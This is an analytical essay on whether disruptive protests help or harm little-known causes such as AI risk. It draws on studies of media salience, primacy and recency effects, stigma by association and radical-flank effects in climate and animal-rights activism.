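Vandeweerdt's experiments support the premise that coverage makes an issue more salient, but they don't show that coverage of a blockade does so better than other coverage. The control groups read nothing, and an article about a flood or a scientific report might have raised mentions of climate change just as much. Vandeweerdt answers that other coverage is hard to get, since even a large peaceful march attracts little. Jennings and Saunders's estimate of 5,000 extra marchers for one extra article gives her some support.

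The experimental setting may also exaggerate the effect. Participants named the problems they considered most important right after reading about a climate protest, when the subject was fresh in their minds. Outside an experiment, people might skip the article or soon forget it, although they might also see many more like it.

### The effect of the starting level

Percentage increases also make it hard to compare familiar issues with unfamiliar ones. Suppose 2 percent of people name one issue as a top problem and 40 percent name another, and a blockade raises each figure by two percentage points. The first figure has doubled and the second has grown by only a twentieth. But the effect is the same for both issues, since in a town of 1,000 adults, 20 more people now name each one.

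A pollster would be much more likely to notice the first change. If she interviews 1,000 people before the blockade and another 1,000 after, the number who name the little-known issue goes from about 20 to about 40, which would rarely happen by chance. The number who name the well-known issue goes from about 400 to about 420, and two such polls often differ by that much when nothing has changed. Studies could therefore appear to show that disruption works better for obscure causes even if it brings the same number of people to every cause.

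A group that wants volunteers gains equally in both cases, but one that wants its issue to overtake others on a politician's list may gain more when the issue starts at a low level, where many issues are close together. In Gallup's September 2026 poll, two more points would have raised computers and technology from 1 percent to 3, level with healthcare. The same gain for the economy, at 31 percent, would not have changed the ranking.

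High starting levels may also help explain why concern about climate change barely moves. About half of Streyczek's respondents already worried "much" about it, the highest answer available, so they could not show any increase. In a 2023 survey that Berglund and colleagues commissioned, 82 percent of British respondents agreed that climate change was an important issue. Concern has more room to rise when fewer people are already worried. For AI risk, salience has more room to rise than concern, which is already widespread.

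### Whether less familiar issues gain more

None of these studies compares the effect of disruption on well-known and little-known issues. The closest evidence comes from Just Stop Oil's demand that the British government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Almost everyone in Britain was familiar with climate change, but far fewer had a settled view on licences. In YouGov polls from May to July 2023, 22 to 29 percent said they did not know whether they supported a ban.

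The number of news articles that mentioned the licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. Berglund and colleagues found that coverage of the two generally rose and fell together, often with licences slightly behind. They think it unlikely that this was a coincidence, but say it does not prove that the protests caused the increase in coverage of licences. The two main parties took opposing positions on licences that summer, and their dispute would have produced many articles even without the protests.

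The protests' effect on coverage is hard to separate from that of the party dispute. The Conservative energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", so the government was using the protests in an argument it may have wanted to have anyway. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the group helped to make licences a political issue, which seems reasonable, but nobody can tell how many of the roughly 1,200 extra articles it caused.

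In the terms used for the AI polls, Just Stop Oil's protests produced awareness of the group without much knowledge of its demand. In a survey of 250 people in late July 2023, 83 percent had heard of the group, but only 7 percent (17 people) could state its demand with reasonable accuracy. To count as accurate, an answer had to say that the group opposed new fossil fuel production, not that it wanted all use of oil to stop at once. The sample was not representative of the country, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

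Disruption could draw more attention to an unfamiliar issue than to a familiar one, since a single article may contain most of what a reader has ever heard about the subject. But the effect could also be smaller, because the article has to explain the protesters' demand, whereas a report on a climate protest only has to remind people of something they already understand. Even so, most articles about Just Stop Oil did not mention the new oil and gas licences it opposed. I expect a group's name to spread faster than an understanding of its cause, as also happened with Extinction Rebellion.

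Public opinion on licences moved against Just Stop Oil for a time. In May 2023, more people supported a ban on licences than opposed it, but by July opponents outnumbered supporters. The shift came mainly from people who had voted Conservative in 2019. Berglund and colleagues attribute the shift to the government's case about energy security, since so few people knew what the protesters were demanding. By February 2025, supporters were ahead again, in roughly the same proportions as in May 2023. General worry about climate change hardly changed throughout the campaign.

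A protest can also affect politicians without first changing the public's priorities. Wouters and Lefevere cite Wouters and Walgrave (2017) for the view that journalists, politicians and other groups take a protest's features into account, even where those features do little to increase later coverage. Oil and gas licences partly fit this pattern, because both main parties took a public stand on them while most people still did not know what Just Stop Oil wanted. A campaign might therefore get an obscure issue onto the political agenda well before the public counts it among the top problems.

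### How long the attention lasts

In Jennings and Saunders's data, the extra coverage after a large demonstration had mostly gone by the third week. The small rise in environmental concern around the London protest lasted longer and showed no sign of falling three to six weeks afterwards, but Kenward and Brick did not follow the panel beyond that. The experiments with news articles measured salience within minutes of reading, so they can't show whether a reader would still name the environment a week later.

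Continued protest can keep an issue in the news. Coverage of oil and gas licences was lower when Just Stop Oil was quiet and rose when the group was back in the news. But this stopped working in the months when the group got the most attention, because journalists wrote about the protesters instead of the issue. In the *Guardian*, which was relatively sympathetic to the group, 19 of the 27 articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil in April 2022 stated its demand clearly, but only 2 of 34 did in June 2023.

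Berglund and colleagues also read 60 articles drawn from all newspapers in those two months. The share quoting activists had roughly halved, while more articles quoted politicians, businesses and annoyed members of the public. This is one campaign, and another group might manage its publicity better. If the pattern is common, activists for a little-known cause have their best chance to explain it in the first weeks of a campaign, when journalists still need to tell readers who the protesters are and what they want.

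## How first impressions of an unfamiliar issue form and fade

The extra news coverage that follows a protest is mostly gone within three weeks. If dislike of the cause fades as quickly, the stigma argument's third premise, that the impression lasts, is false. Psychologists have found that early information sometimes affects people's judgments more than later information and sometimes less, so whether the premise holds depends on the conditions under which people hear about a cause.

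### Why early information can count for more

The primacy effect occurs when early information counts more than later information in a final judgement. Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, read lists of adjectives to college students and asked them to describe the person the words referred to. One group of 34 heard that he was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Another group of 24 heard the same six words in reverse order.

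Most students who heard "intelligent" before "envious" described an able man with some faults, while most who heard "envious" before "intelligent" described a man whose problems held back his abilities. The order also changed what the words in the middle meant to them. Many in the first group thought an impulsive, critical man sounded forceful, while many in the second thought he sounded maladjusted.

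Asch thought that the first words describing a person set the direction of an impression, and that listeners fitted the later words to it. He stressed that coming first mattered less than how the early words related to the later ones. "Envious" changes how people understand "critical" because both describe the same man's character. A blocked road may affect how people understand later news about the protesters, but it has little to do with whether engineers can control an advanced AI system. If Asch was right, a bad first encounter should do more lasting harm to opinions of a protest group than to opinions of the risk it warns about.

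There were many exceptions, even in this simple task. Another 24 students heard the list in both orders and described the man after each, and 10 of them said their impression had not changed. Some had waited for the whole list before making up their minds. In a different list, Asch put "evasive" before or after six mostly favourable words, and the effect of order was less clear. Some students who heard "evasive" last ignored it, while others said it overturned their whole idea of the man.

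He also split the six original adjectives into two sets of three and presented them to 52 students as descriptions of two different people. When he told them that both sets described one man, 32 had difficulty combining them, compared with 9 of 24 who heard all six words as one description from the start. But 33 of the 52 said they had dropped both earlier impressions and formed a new one. Someone with a fixed idea of "the people who block roads" may be just as surprised to learn that a respected scientist shares their worry, and may revise her idea of both.

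These students wrote their descriptions minutes after hearing about an invented person. Asch acknowledged that this was very different from watching a real person. His experiments show that early information can affect how people interpret later information, but they can't show whether this effect lasts a month.

### When later information counts for more

In other experiments, people gave more weight to the latest information, which is called a recency effect. Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, tried to explain both results with one model. In the model, a person starts from her current belief and adjusts it for each new piece of evidence. Evidence against a belief weakens it more when the belief is strong, and evidence for it strengthens it more when the belief is weak.

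A simplified version shows why this favours recent information. Suppose a belief runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and a reader starts at 0.5. Each favourable report moves her belief halfway to 1, and each unfavourable report moves it halfway to 0. If the favourable report comes first, her belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the unfavourable report comes first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. In both cases, her final belief leans towards the later report.

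Hogarth and Einhorn did not expect recency everywhere:

| How people receive the evidence | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A few simple, mixed items, with one judgement at the end | Primacy |
| A few mixed items, with a judgement after each | Recency |
| A few complex, mixed items | Recency |
| A long series of mixed items | A shift towards primacy |
| Items that all point the same way | No effect of order |

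Asch's adjectives fit the top row. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) makes the bottom row's prediction for auditors, who collect evidence about a company's accounts one item at a time.

Later tests support the prediction of recency. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that the latest item counted for more when the evidence conflicted, especially when the items were further apart in value. Training people to understand the task did not remove the effect. But in Sarnoff's experiment on belief updating, order mattered for only a quarter to a third of participants, who overreacted to the latest signal when it conflicted with what they already believed.

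News about a little-known cause mostly resembles the conditions for recency, because articles are complex, arrive one at a time and often disagree. A cause that stays in the news for years produces a long series of articles, which would favour primacy. But people in these experiments usually saw all the evidence in one sitting, so they had no time to forget the early items, while newspaper readers have weeks.

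### Opinions over days and weeks

How long a first impression lasts depends partly on whether people form a judgement they can remember. Suppose a woman reads about a blockade and immediately decides that the cause is foolish. A month later she may have forgotten which road the protesters blocked, but she still thinks the cause is foolish. Her neighbour reads the same article without forming a view. When a pollster calls him, he has to form an opinion from what he can recall, which is mostly last week's news.

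Political scientists would call the woman's judgement "on-line", meaning that she keeps a running evaluation. Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau (1995), in *The Responsive Voter*, found strong evidence that people do this with election candidates. Voters adjusted their overall opinion of a candidate as each campaign message arrived, and could recall that opinion after they had forgotten most of the messages. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) cite Hastie and Park (1986) for the general pattern that running evaluations tend to favour early information (primacy), while judgements from memory tend to favour recent information (recency).

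This seems to contradict Hogarth and Einhorn, who expected later items to have more influence when people give a judgement after every item. The length of the delay probably explains the difference. Within a single session, people still remember the early items, so having judged them doesn't preserve anything they would otherwise forget. After a month, that judgement may be all they remember of the first article.

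Chong and Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, tested this with competing political messages. One of their topics was the Patriot Act, which widened the American government's surveillance powers after the 11 September 2001 attacks. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. But people who evaluated the messages deliberately as they came in held steadier opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard first.

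A bad impression, then, generally lasts only if people form a verdict at the first encounter and keep it. A driver stuck behind a blockade for two hours very likely does. Someone who skims an article about an unfamiliar group has much less reason to, and a blockade that makes the national news reaches far more readers than drivers. British opinion turned against Just Stop Oil's position on licences only temporarily, which is consistent with this, although a change of government may also have contributed to the recovery.

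The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (Druckman and Bolsen, 2011), which reports experiments on genetically modified food and on carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon with possible uses in energy. Few people know much about nanotubes, which makes them a better stand-in for an obscure cause than the Patriot Act. Facts influenced opinions no more than background factors such as people's values did, and adding facts to an argument made it little more persuasive. Once people had a clear initial opinion, they interpreted new facts to fit it.

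A hostile first opinion of a cause could last in the same way, because people who hold it would discount evidence against it. But the result depends on people having a *clear* opinion, which one article about a traffic jam may not give them. If people instead first learn of the cause through an argument they find convincing, the same effect should lead them to discount later bad publicity.

A follow-up suggests that campaigners can prepare people for hostile messages. Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, studied nanotubes and hydraulic fracturing for gas, using nationally representative samples of Americans. Some participants read a warning that people would try to politicise the science. The warning weakened the effect of later attempts to do so and made participants respond more to information about what scientists agree on. Moderate groups might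 try something similar before a blockade, but they would have to reach the public first, which is hard to do for a little-known cause.

### A model of weak and strong opinions

An averaging model makes it easier to see what the third premise requires. Opinions of a cause run from −3 (very hostile) to +3 (very favourable), and a person's opinion is the average of her starting view and every message she has heard. Both people below start out neutral, at 0. Ana has barely heard of the cause, so her starting view counts as much as one message. Ben has followed it for years, so his counts as much as twenty. Their opinions are then:

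opinion = (sum of all messages) ÷ (weight of starting view + number of messages)

The first message, a report about a blockade, scores −2. It moves Ana to −2 ÷ 2 = −1 and Ben to −2 ÷ 21, or about −0.1. Four favourable messages follow, each scoring +1.

| Messages heard so far | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| The blockade | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| The blockade and one favourable message | −0.33 | −0.05 |
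| The blockade and two | 0 | 0 |
| The blockade and three | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| The blockade and four | +0.33 | +0.08 |

The blockade moves Ana about ten times as far as Ben. But each favourable message also moves her much further than him, and after two of these messages both are back at neutral. Because Ana's attitude is weak, the blockade changes it easily, and so do later messages. People who make the stigma argument often use her weak attitude to explain why the first encounter matters so much, but then assume that the attitude she forms from it is strong.

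Although Ana recovers to +0.33, she would have reached +0.8 if she had heard only the four favourable messages. The gap narrows to about 0.13 after twenty favourable messages but never closes. However, if newspapers published those four articles only because of the blockade, she would otherwise have stayed at 0, and the blockade left her slightly more favourable.

The model has no primacy effect because it averages the messages, and their order doesn't change the average. We can add one by giving the first message extra weight. The blockade would then have to count for more than two ordinary messages to keep Ana below zero after she has heard all four favourable ones. That is possible if she was stuck in the traffic, but unlikely if she only saw a short news item.

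In late 2026, most people were more like Ben in their views of AI and more like Ana in their views of the protest groups. Some had formed views about AI's dangers from films long before any protest. News about AI arrives every day from many sources, whereas a small group may appear in the news only when it blocks something again. If Ana's four later messages about the group all score −2, she ends at about −1.7. A bad opinion of the group could therefore last because later coverage is just as bad, even if first impressions have no special influence.

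### What would make the impression last

Ana recovers only because she goes on hearing about the cause. If she stops listening after the blockade, she stays at −1.

Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, showed how avoidance can preserve bad impressions even when people draw sensible conclusions from what they see. Suppose someone meets a new colleague on a day when he is unusually rude. She then avoids him, so she never learns that he is normally pleasant. If he had been unusually charming that day, she would have sought him out again and soon found out what he was like. Mistaken dislike therefore tends to last longer than mistaken liking.

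Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, used a computer game to study how people form attitudes. Players saw beans of various shapes and patterns and chose whether to eat each one. Good beans added points and bad beans subtracted them, but players could learn which kind a bean was only by eating it. They learned to recognise the bad beans better than the good ones, because they avoided some good beans they had mistaken for bad ones. This difference disappeared when the game revealed every bean's value, whether or not the player ate it.

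News about a large public issue is closer to the version of the game that reveals every bean. Ana can skip an article, but she will still see the headline, and a friend may bring up the issue at dinner. Two favourable messages that reach her by accident are enough to return her to neutral, so her dislike would last only if she avoided almost all news of the issue. That is far easier with an obscure cause than with AI in 2026. Mild dislike may not even make her avoid the subject, since people also read about things that annoy them. Disruptive climate protests, for example, drew more engagement on social media.

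Ana might instead look for reasons to think she was right. If she finds four hostile messages of −1, she stays at −1. If she finds two hostile and two favourable ones, she moves to −0.33. The result is the same if she hears four favourable messages but treats them as neutral, much as Druckman and Bolsen's participants interpreted new facts to suit their opinions. Her first impression therefore persists in full only if her search is very one-sided. People with weak attitudes also have little reason to make the effort, so biased search is more likely among those whose politics already incline them against the protesters.

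A label could last more easily. If journalists call a group "extremists" in every article, Ana will see that judgment each time she reads one, even if she has forgotten the blockade. Asch found that one word could change several judgments about a person. He gave 90 students a list of someone's traits that included "warm", and 76 others the same list with "cold" in its place. The swap changed whether most students thought the person was generous, happy, humorous and popular, but it made little or no difference to how honest, reliable or strong they thought he was.

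A label may also change how people interpret later information. In another of Asch's experiments, students gave gentler synonyms for "calm" when it followed "kind, wise, honest" than when it followed "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous". Similarly, a reader who knows a group as extremists might take a report of its "determination" as a threat. The label would then turn a favourable message into a hostile one, which it would have to do to keep Ana at −1. Whether the label would also affect her view of groups that never blocked a road depends on how far dislike spreads from protesters to their cause.

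### Bad reviews of unknown books

Bad publicity may even help something that nobody has heard of. In *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity*, Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen (2010) studied the weekly sales of 244 hardcover novels published between 2001 and 2003 and reviewed by the *New York Times*. They compared each book's sales just after its review with its previous sales trend. Because the newspaper had reviewed every book in the study, its preference for promising books could not explain the results.

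Good reviews raised sales by between 32 and 52 percent, whether or not the author was well known. Bad reviews lowered sales by about 15 percent for authors with at least ten earlier books, though this estimate is imprecise. For authors with at most one earlier book, bad reviews raised sales by 45 percent, and the difference between the effects of good and bad reviews was too small to detect.

Berger and colleagues explain this by separating awareness of a book from opinion of it. A bad review of a new Stephen King novel can only lower people's opinion of it, because they already know about the book. Few people have heard of a first novel, so even a bad review can help sales by making them aware of it. Berger and colleagues also propose that people may later remember the title but forget that the review was bad. They expect this mostly with unfamiliar products, because people pay less attention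 to the review and have less background knowledge to help them remember it.

If people treat causes in the same way, the attention outlasts the stigma. But the sales figures only weakly support the idea that people forget the criticism, because sales rose in the week right after the review, when most buyers had had little time to forget what they had read. They more likely learned of the book and decided that it sounded interesting despite the critic.

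A book review tells people what the book is about. In the reviews Berger and colleagues studied, only about 7 of 45 sentences on average expressed an opinion, and most of the rest described the plot and characters. The researchers counted a review as negative if fewer than half of its opinions were positive, so some of the "bad" reviews were fairly mild. News about a blockade often tells readers much less about the cause. Most articles about Just Stop Oil left out its demand on licences, and readers can't decide that a demand sounds reasonable without knowing what it is.

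Backing a cause also differs from buying a novel. A novel can succeed with very few readers. Half of the books in the study sold fewer than about 370 copies a week, and at that level a 45 percent rise is roughly 165 extra buyers across the United States. They can buy the book privately and put it down if they don't like it. Someone who joins a campaign may have to defend it to friends who have heard only about the traffic disruption.

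Sorensen, one of the three researchers, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies tend to worry either about whether people like their product or about whether people know it exists. He said any publicity is valuable to the second group. Campaigners for a new law have both worries, because people who dislike the proposal can do more than ignore it, as they would a novel they disliked, and can vote against the politicians who support it.

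## When dislike of protesters spreads to their cause

Someone who votes against a proposal may object to what it would do, or she may simply dislike the people who brought it to her attention. Stigma by association is the spread of dislike from one group to other people and ideas that an audience connects with it. A reader who dislikes a blockade could think less of any of these:

- the radical group that blocked the road
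- moderate groups that work on the same problem
- the problem itself, which she may come to worry about less
- the specific demand that the protesters made

These opinions can change independently. In Vandeweerdt's study, for example, Danes who read about a blockade became more supportive of new motorways but stayed just as concerned about the climate. The stigma argument's second premise holds only if dislike spreads from the radical group to something else on the list.

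### From the protesters to the cause

Dislike of protesters spread to their cause in most of the six experiments that Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) report in *The Activist's Dilemma*. They registered three of the experiments in advance. In each experiment, they gave people a protest scenario and varied how extreme the protesters' actions were. In one scenario, described in a *Washington Examiner* column of the same name, animal rights activists either broke into a testing facility and freed the animals or marched peacefully outside. In others, protesters blocked highways or vandalised property.

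In all six experiments by Feinberg and his colleagues, people supported a movement less when its protesters took more extreme action. In five of the six, they also supported its central cause less, largely regardless of their own ideology. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that extreme protest made people identify less with the movement, as the researchers had expected.

The issues, as listed by the University of Toronto's Rotman School, were all well known: Donald Trump's campaign, police violence against black people, abortion, gun control and animal rights. Most participants probably had views on several already, yet their support for the cause still fell. People with no settled view might shift further, though they might also shift back more easily, like Ana in the averaging model. Outside an experiment, other events can also affect opinion. Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective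 Aren’t The Same* gives the example of a violent crackdown, which may increase support for the protesters even if they used extreme tactics.

James Ozden, in notes titled *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that everyone in these experiments hears about a protest, whereas in real life many more people hear about a disruptive protest than about a quiet one. This bears on the attention argument's fourth premise, that worse opinion does not cancel the gain. Suppose 1,000 people read about a march and 10,000 read about a blockade, and support for the cause rises by 3 percentage points among the march's readers and 1 point among the blockade's. The march wins 30 supporters and the blockade wins 100, although the march persuades a larger share of its readers. But if reading about the blockade lowers support by 1 point, the cause loses 100 supporters, and a larger audience would increase the loss.

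Comparing an extreme protest with a moderate one cannot distinguish these cases, because the blockade does worse per reader in both. Researchers need a group that reads about no protest. Vandeweerdt's British trial included such a group and found a small rise in support for environmental policies, so climate protest may be the more favourable case.

Experiments comparing extreme and moderate climate protests have produced conflicting evidence on whether dislike of protesters spreads to their cause. Jarren Nylund and colleagues (2025), as described in Anthropocene, studied 178 Australian psychology students and a politically representative sample of 511 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about activists who either held placards at a peaceful rally or blockaded and spray-painted property. In both studies, participants considered the disruptive activists less moral and supported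 them less. The British study also measured attitudes beyond those toward the protest group. Participants who read about the blockade were more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it, and the researchers found no loss of support for the wider climate movement.

Nylund suggests that the public may distinguish activists from their cause more clearly on climate change than on other issues, and that support for climate action may be hard to weaken because the problem is so widely recognised. Neither would protect a cause that people are hearing about for the first time.

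The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports lower support for policies to limit climate change as well as for the movement. This could still be compatible with Nylund's result, because an extreme protest may make people worry more about the climate while putting them off the measures that activists want, which, unlike worrying, may raise their fuel bills.

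### Assimilation and contrast

A radical group's blockade can help or hurt moderate groups. People judge how extreme a group is partly by what they compare it with, so a radical group can make moderate ones seem more or less extreme.

Assimilation means judging a group as similar to an extreme example. Suppose a woman reads about a group that holds vigils for the climate. She thinks of its members as "climate protesters", which reminds her of a roadblock, and she assumes they are the sort of people who would block a road. She then trusts them less than if she had never heard of the roadblock.

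Contrast means judging a group as different from an extreme example. Suppose the same woman knows that separate organisations are behind the vigil and the roadblock. The roadblock becomes her standard for extreme behaviour, so the vigil looks mild by comparison. She finds it easier to imagine herself at the vigil, so she supports the group holding it more.

How radicals affect an observer's view of a group depends on whether she includes them in her picture of it (assimilation) or uses them as a point of comparison (contrast). Schwarz and Bless (1992) built a general model of social judgement on this distinction. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) apply it to protest in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, attributing negative flank effects to assimilation and positive ones to contrast.

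### Experiments with two groups

Simpson and colleagues ran an experiment on animal rights with 1,116 people and one on climate change with 1,656, all from an online panel. In the climate experiment, participants first read about a group called Climate Action Today. In some versions it held peaceful marches and teach-ins, and in others it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Its demand also varied, from phasing out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years to ending all use of them within a year. Everyone then read the same description of another group, Global Warming Warning, which lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

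| Rating of the moderate group, on a 100-point scale | After reading about a peaceful group | After reading about a violent group |
|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics are | 19 | 15 |
| Identification with it | 54 | 59 |
| Support for it | 69 | 73 |
| Willingness to act for it | 49 | 53 |

These differences are consistent with a contrast effect, but they are small. Support for the moderate group rose by about 0.14 of a standard deviation in both experiments. In the animal rights experiment, the group that used radical tactics lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained.

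Only radical tactics consistently helped the moderates. A radical demand made little difference to them, but it greatly reduced support for the group that made it. Support for an animal rights group averaged 4.46 on a 7-point scale when it wanted better conditions on farms and less meat-eating, and 2.53 when it wanted people to stop using animals for food altogether. This drop was about twice as large as the one from radical tactics, which in this experiment included blocking traffic and dousing streets with blood and entrails.

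Neither experiment found that radical tactics reduced support for the wider cause, such as people's willingness to eat less meat. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result in five of six experiments, from a project that Feinberg and Willer also worked on. One possible reason is that everyone in the later experiments also read about a peaceful group, which may have reminded them that people other than the radicals supported the cause.

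Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method favoured contrast, because participants learned about the two groups in quick succession. Participants also answered comprehension questions about each group, so they were unlikely to confuse them. Even so, the climate experiment showed a trace of assimilation. Part of the moderate group's gain was associated with a belief that other people would support it, and once the researchers accounted for that belief, radical tactics slightly reduced support for the group.

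In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) found a less regular pattern. In the United Kingdom, 485 people read an invented news article about protests against a university that was cutting its sustainable catering, and 455 Americans read one about a campaign to ban fracking in a Utah county. Some participants read about two peaceful groups, some about two violent groups, and some about one of each.

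In the British study, support for the peaceful main group averaged 4.12 out of 7 when the other group was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful. In the American study, the averages were 3.83 and 3.56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison instead lowered support for the American radical group, which averaged 1.91 when the other group was peaceful and 2.70 when it was also violent.

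The American article described the two groups as former allies who had split over tactics, while the British article gave them no shared history. Dasch and colleagues think this may have contributed to the different results. If so, moderates may still share some of the radicals' reputation after publicly breaking with them. But the results may also differ because nearly everyone in the British sample sympathised with environmentalism, and in the American study the moderates gained among the most sympathetic participants.

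The British participants also rated the peaceful group as slightly more extreme when it appeared beside the violent one, though they supported it more. This result doesn't fit Simpson and colleagues' explanation that moderates gain support because they look less radical.

The radicals in both projects used or encouraged violence. They are more like whoever attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, than like people who sit in a road, so the contrast might be weaker for a peaceful blockade.

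### Friends of the Earth and Fridays for Future

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and disrupted traffic for a week. Social Change Lab, which had learned of the plan in advance, commissioned a survey of 1,741 people just before the protest and reached 1,415 of them again afterwards. The share who had heard of Just Stop Oil rose from 87 to 92 percent. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established and more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent.

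A United Nations climate conference began the day before the blockades, so news about it could have caused the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. To check, Social Change Lab tested whether the people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth. They tended to, but the link explains only about a third of the rise. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each point went with 0.09 points more support. That comes to about 0.02 points, while average support rose by 0.06.

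Some of that link may also come from people who were following the news more closely. Social Change Lab replies that general climate news should have made the same people more supportive of climate policies too, and it found no such pattern. But it concedes that asking about a radical and a moderate group in the same survey may have sharpened the contrast between them.

The survey also contained signs of polarisation. Among people who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, those who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to be more supportive of climate policies, while among people who identified weakly with it, those who knew more tended to be less supportive. But the corresponding changes over the two weeks were too small to rule out chance. The pattern may reflect who pays attention to Just Stop Oil more than the effect of its protests.

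German data show a clearer split. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify attitudes towards Fridays for Future in 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. The study compared coverage of Last Generation with coverage of Fridays for Future to allow for changes that would have happened anyway. After a month with more coverage of Last Generation, news articles were more favourable to Fridays for Future than this comparison predicted, and so were comments at left-leaning outlets, but comments at right-leaning outlets were less favourable.

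These gains did not last. People who comment on news sites are also not typical readers, so the split may be narrower among the public. Simpson and colleagues found no difference between Republicans and Democrats, perhaps because nobody in their experiments tried to persuade participants that the radical and moderate groups were the same, as a movement's opponents often do.

### When the radicals are the only group people know

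People who first hear of a cause through a blockade don't know that it has moderate supporters, so they may assume that all its supporters are like the radicals. They would then associate worrying about the problem with blocking roads. If they read about a moderate group a month later, they may assume it is radical too. This is the main theoretical reason to expect radical flanks to do more harm on unfamiliar issues than on familiar ones.

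Two considerations weaken this argument. First, the moderate groups in the experiments were invented, so nobody had heard of them, yet most gained from the comparison. People apparently don't need to know a moderate group beforehand if someone describes it clearly alongside the radicals. A journalist could do this by quoting a moderate group in an article about a blockade. Second, assimilation requires people to see a connection between the protesters and others who support the cause. Someone who barely knows the cause might read a professor's warning about AI without linking it to protesters they saw last month.

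Nobody appears to have tested directly whether flank effects depend on how familiar an issue is. The studies all used issues that people had very probably heard of, even where the groups were new to them:

| Study | Familiarity of the issue | Familiarity of the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | High (abortion, guns, policing) | No separate moderate group |
| Simpson and colleagues | High (animal rights, climate) | None before the experiment |
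| Dasch and colleagues | The local disputes were new, the environmental issues were not | None before the experiment |
| Nylund and colleagues | High (climate) | No separate group, but a well-known movement |
| Social Change Lab | High (climate) | High (Friends of the Earth) |
| Mayrhofer and colleagues | High (climate) | High (Fridays for Future) |

A direct test could use a real but obscure issue. Researchers would explain it neutrally to half the participants, wait a week, show everyone the same report of a blockade, and later describe a moderate group to them. If the theory is right, participants who didn't receive the explanation should think worse of that group than those who did. Varying the delay before participants read about the moderates would also test Simpson and colleagues' suggestion that assimilation becomes more likely over time.

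The indirect evidence is mixed. Mayrhofer and colleagues observe that the studies finding negative effects have mostly used fictional groups in laboratories, while studies of real groups more often find neutral or positive effects. They suggest that experiments measure a first reaction, which may soften as people get used to the protesters. If so, the negative findings are a better guide to an obscure cause than to climate change, because most of the obscure cause's audience is still reacting to its protesters for the first time.

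*Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* reports that German protests raised concern most when the population was "not yet broadly sensitized" to the consequences of climate change. It found no significant fall in concern after confrontational protests. Germans had already heard of climate change, so the result applies to people who were not yet very worried rather than people who knew nothing about the issue. It still counts against the idea that protest necessarily does worse with a less engaged public.

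However, Common Dreams reported that in a survey of 120 experts on social movements, nearly seven in ten academics considered disruptive tactics at least quite important to a movement's success, particularly if its demands already had wide support.

AI risk falls between these cases. By late 2026, most Americans had followed news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, so they could associate worry about AI with executives and researchers as well as protesters. But many may still have been unable to name a moderate group campaigning on the issue. The concern is therefore better protected from stigma than the moderate campaigners are.

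### Action logic

Action logic is the visible link between a protest's target and its aim. Blockading an oil terminal to protest against oil has strong action logic, while throwing soup at a painting has very little.

The link between a protest's target and its aim should matter more when the audience does not know the aim. Someone who knows what Just Stop Oil wants can connect soup thrown at a painting to oil, but someone who has never heard of the group has only the scene to go on. She can guess that activists lying down at the gates of a slaughterhouse object to killing animals, and she may even agree. If they attack a painting instead, she has no reason to weigh against her annoyance unless a journalist explains the cause.

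However, protests with weak action logic, meaning little logical connection between the protest and its aim, seem to attract more attention. *Making a Scene and Making Sense* examined two British groups, Just Stop Oil and Animal Rising, according to the Commons Library's summary. The researchers classified protests by how directly they related to the issue, according to Faunalytics' *Do Protests Need To Make Sense To Make Money?* Highly disruptive protests with weak action logic got the most media coverage and, through it, more donations. Each additional protest in a week was associated with about 20 more donations.

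Donations are a poor measure of public opinion, because a few thousand enthusiasts can give generously to a group that most people dislike. Donors also understand the group well enough to want to help it. People may learn least about an unknown cause from the actions that get the most coverage.

There is less evidence that a weak link between a protest and its cause reduces public support for the cause. Commons Library cites Fuller and colleagues (2025) and Feinberg's experiments as evidence that disruptive and provocative tactics can reduce support for both activists and their cause, but this doesn't separate the effect of a protest's logic from that of its disruptiveness. PsyPost reports that people in two small studies by Badullovich and colleagues considered some tactics and targets more appropriate than others. One of the studies was a pilot, and Badullovich wants a larger sample before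 drawing firm conclusions.

Nylund and colleagues came closer to isolating the link. Their protesters targeted either a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shop or shopping centre, and the choice of target made no difference to how participants judged the protesters. Nylund suggests that participants may have seen both the company's employees and the shoppers as ordinary people. Participants also knew what climate activists want, so they had little need to infer it from the target. The result might have been different for a cause they had never heard of.

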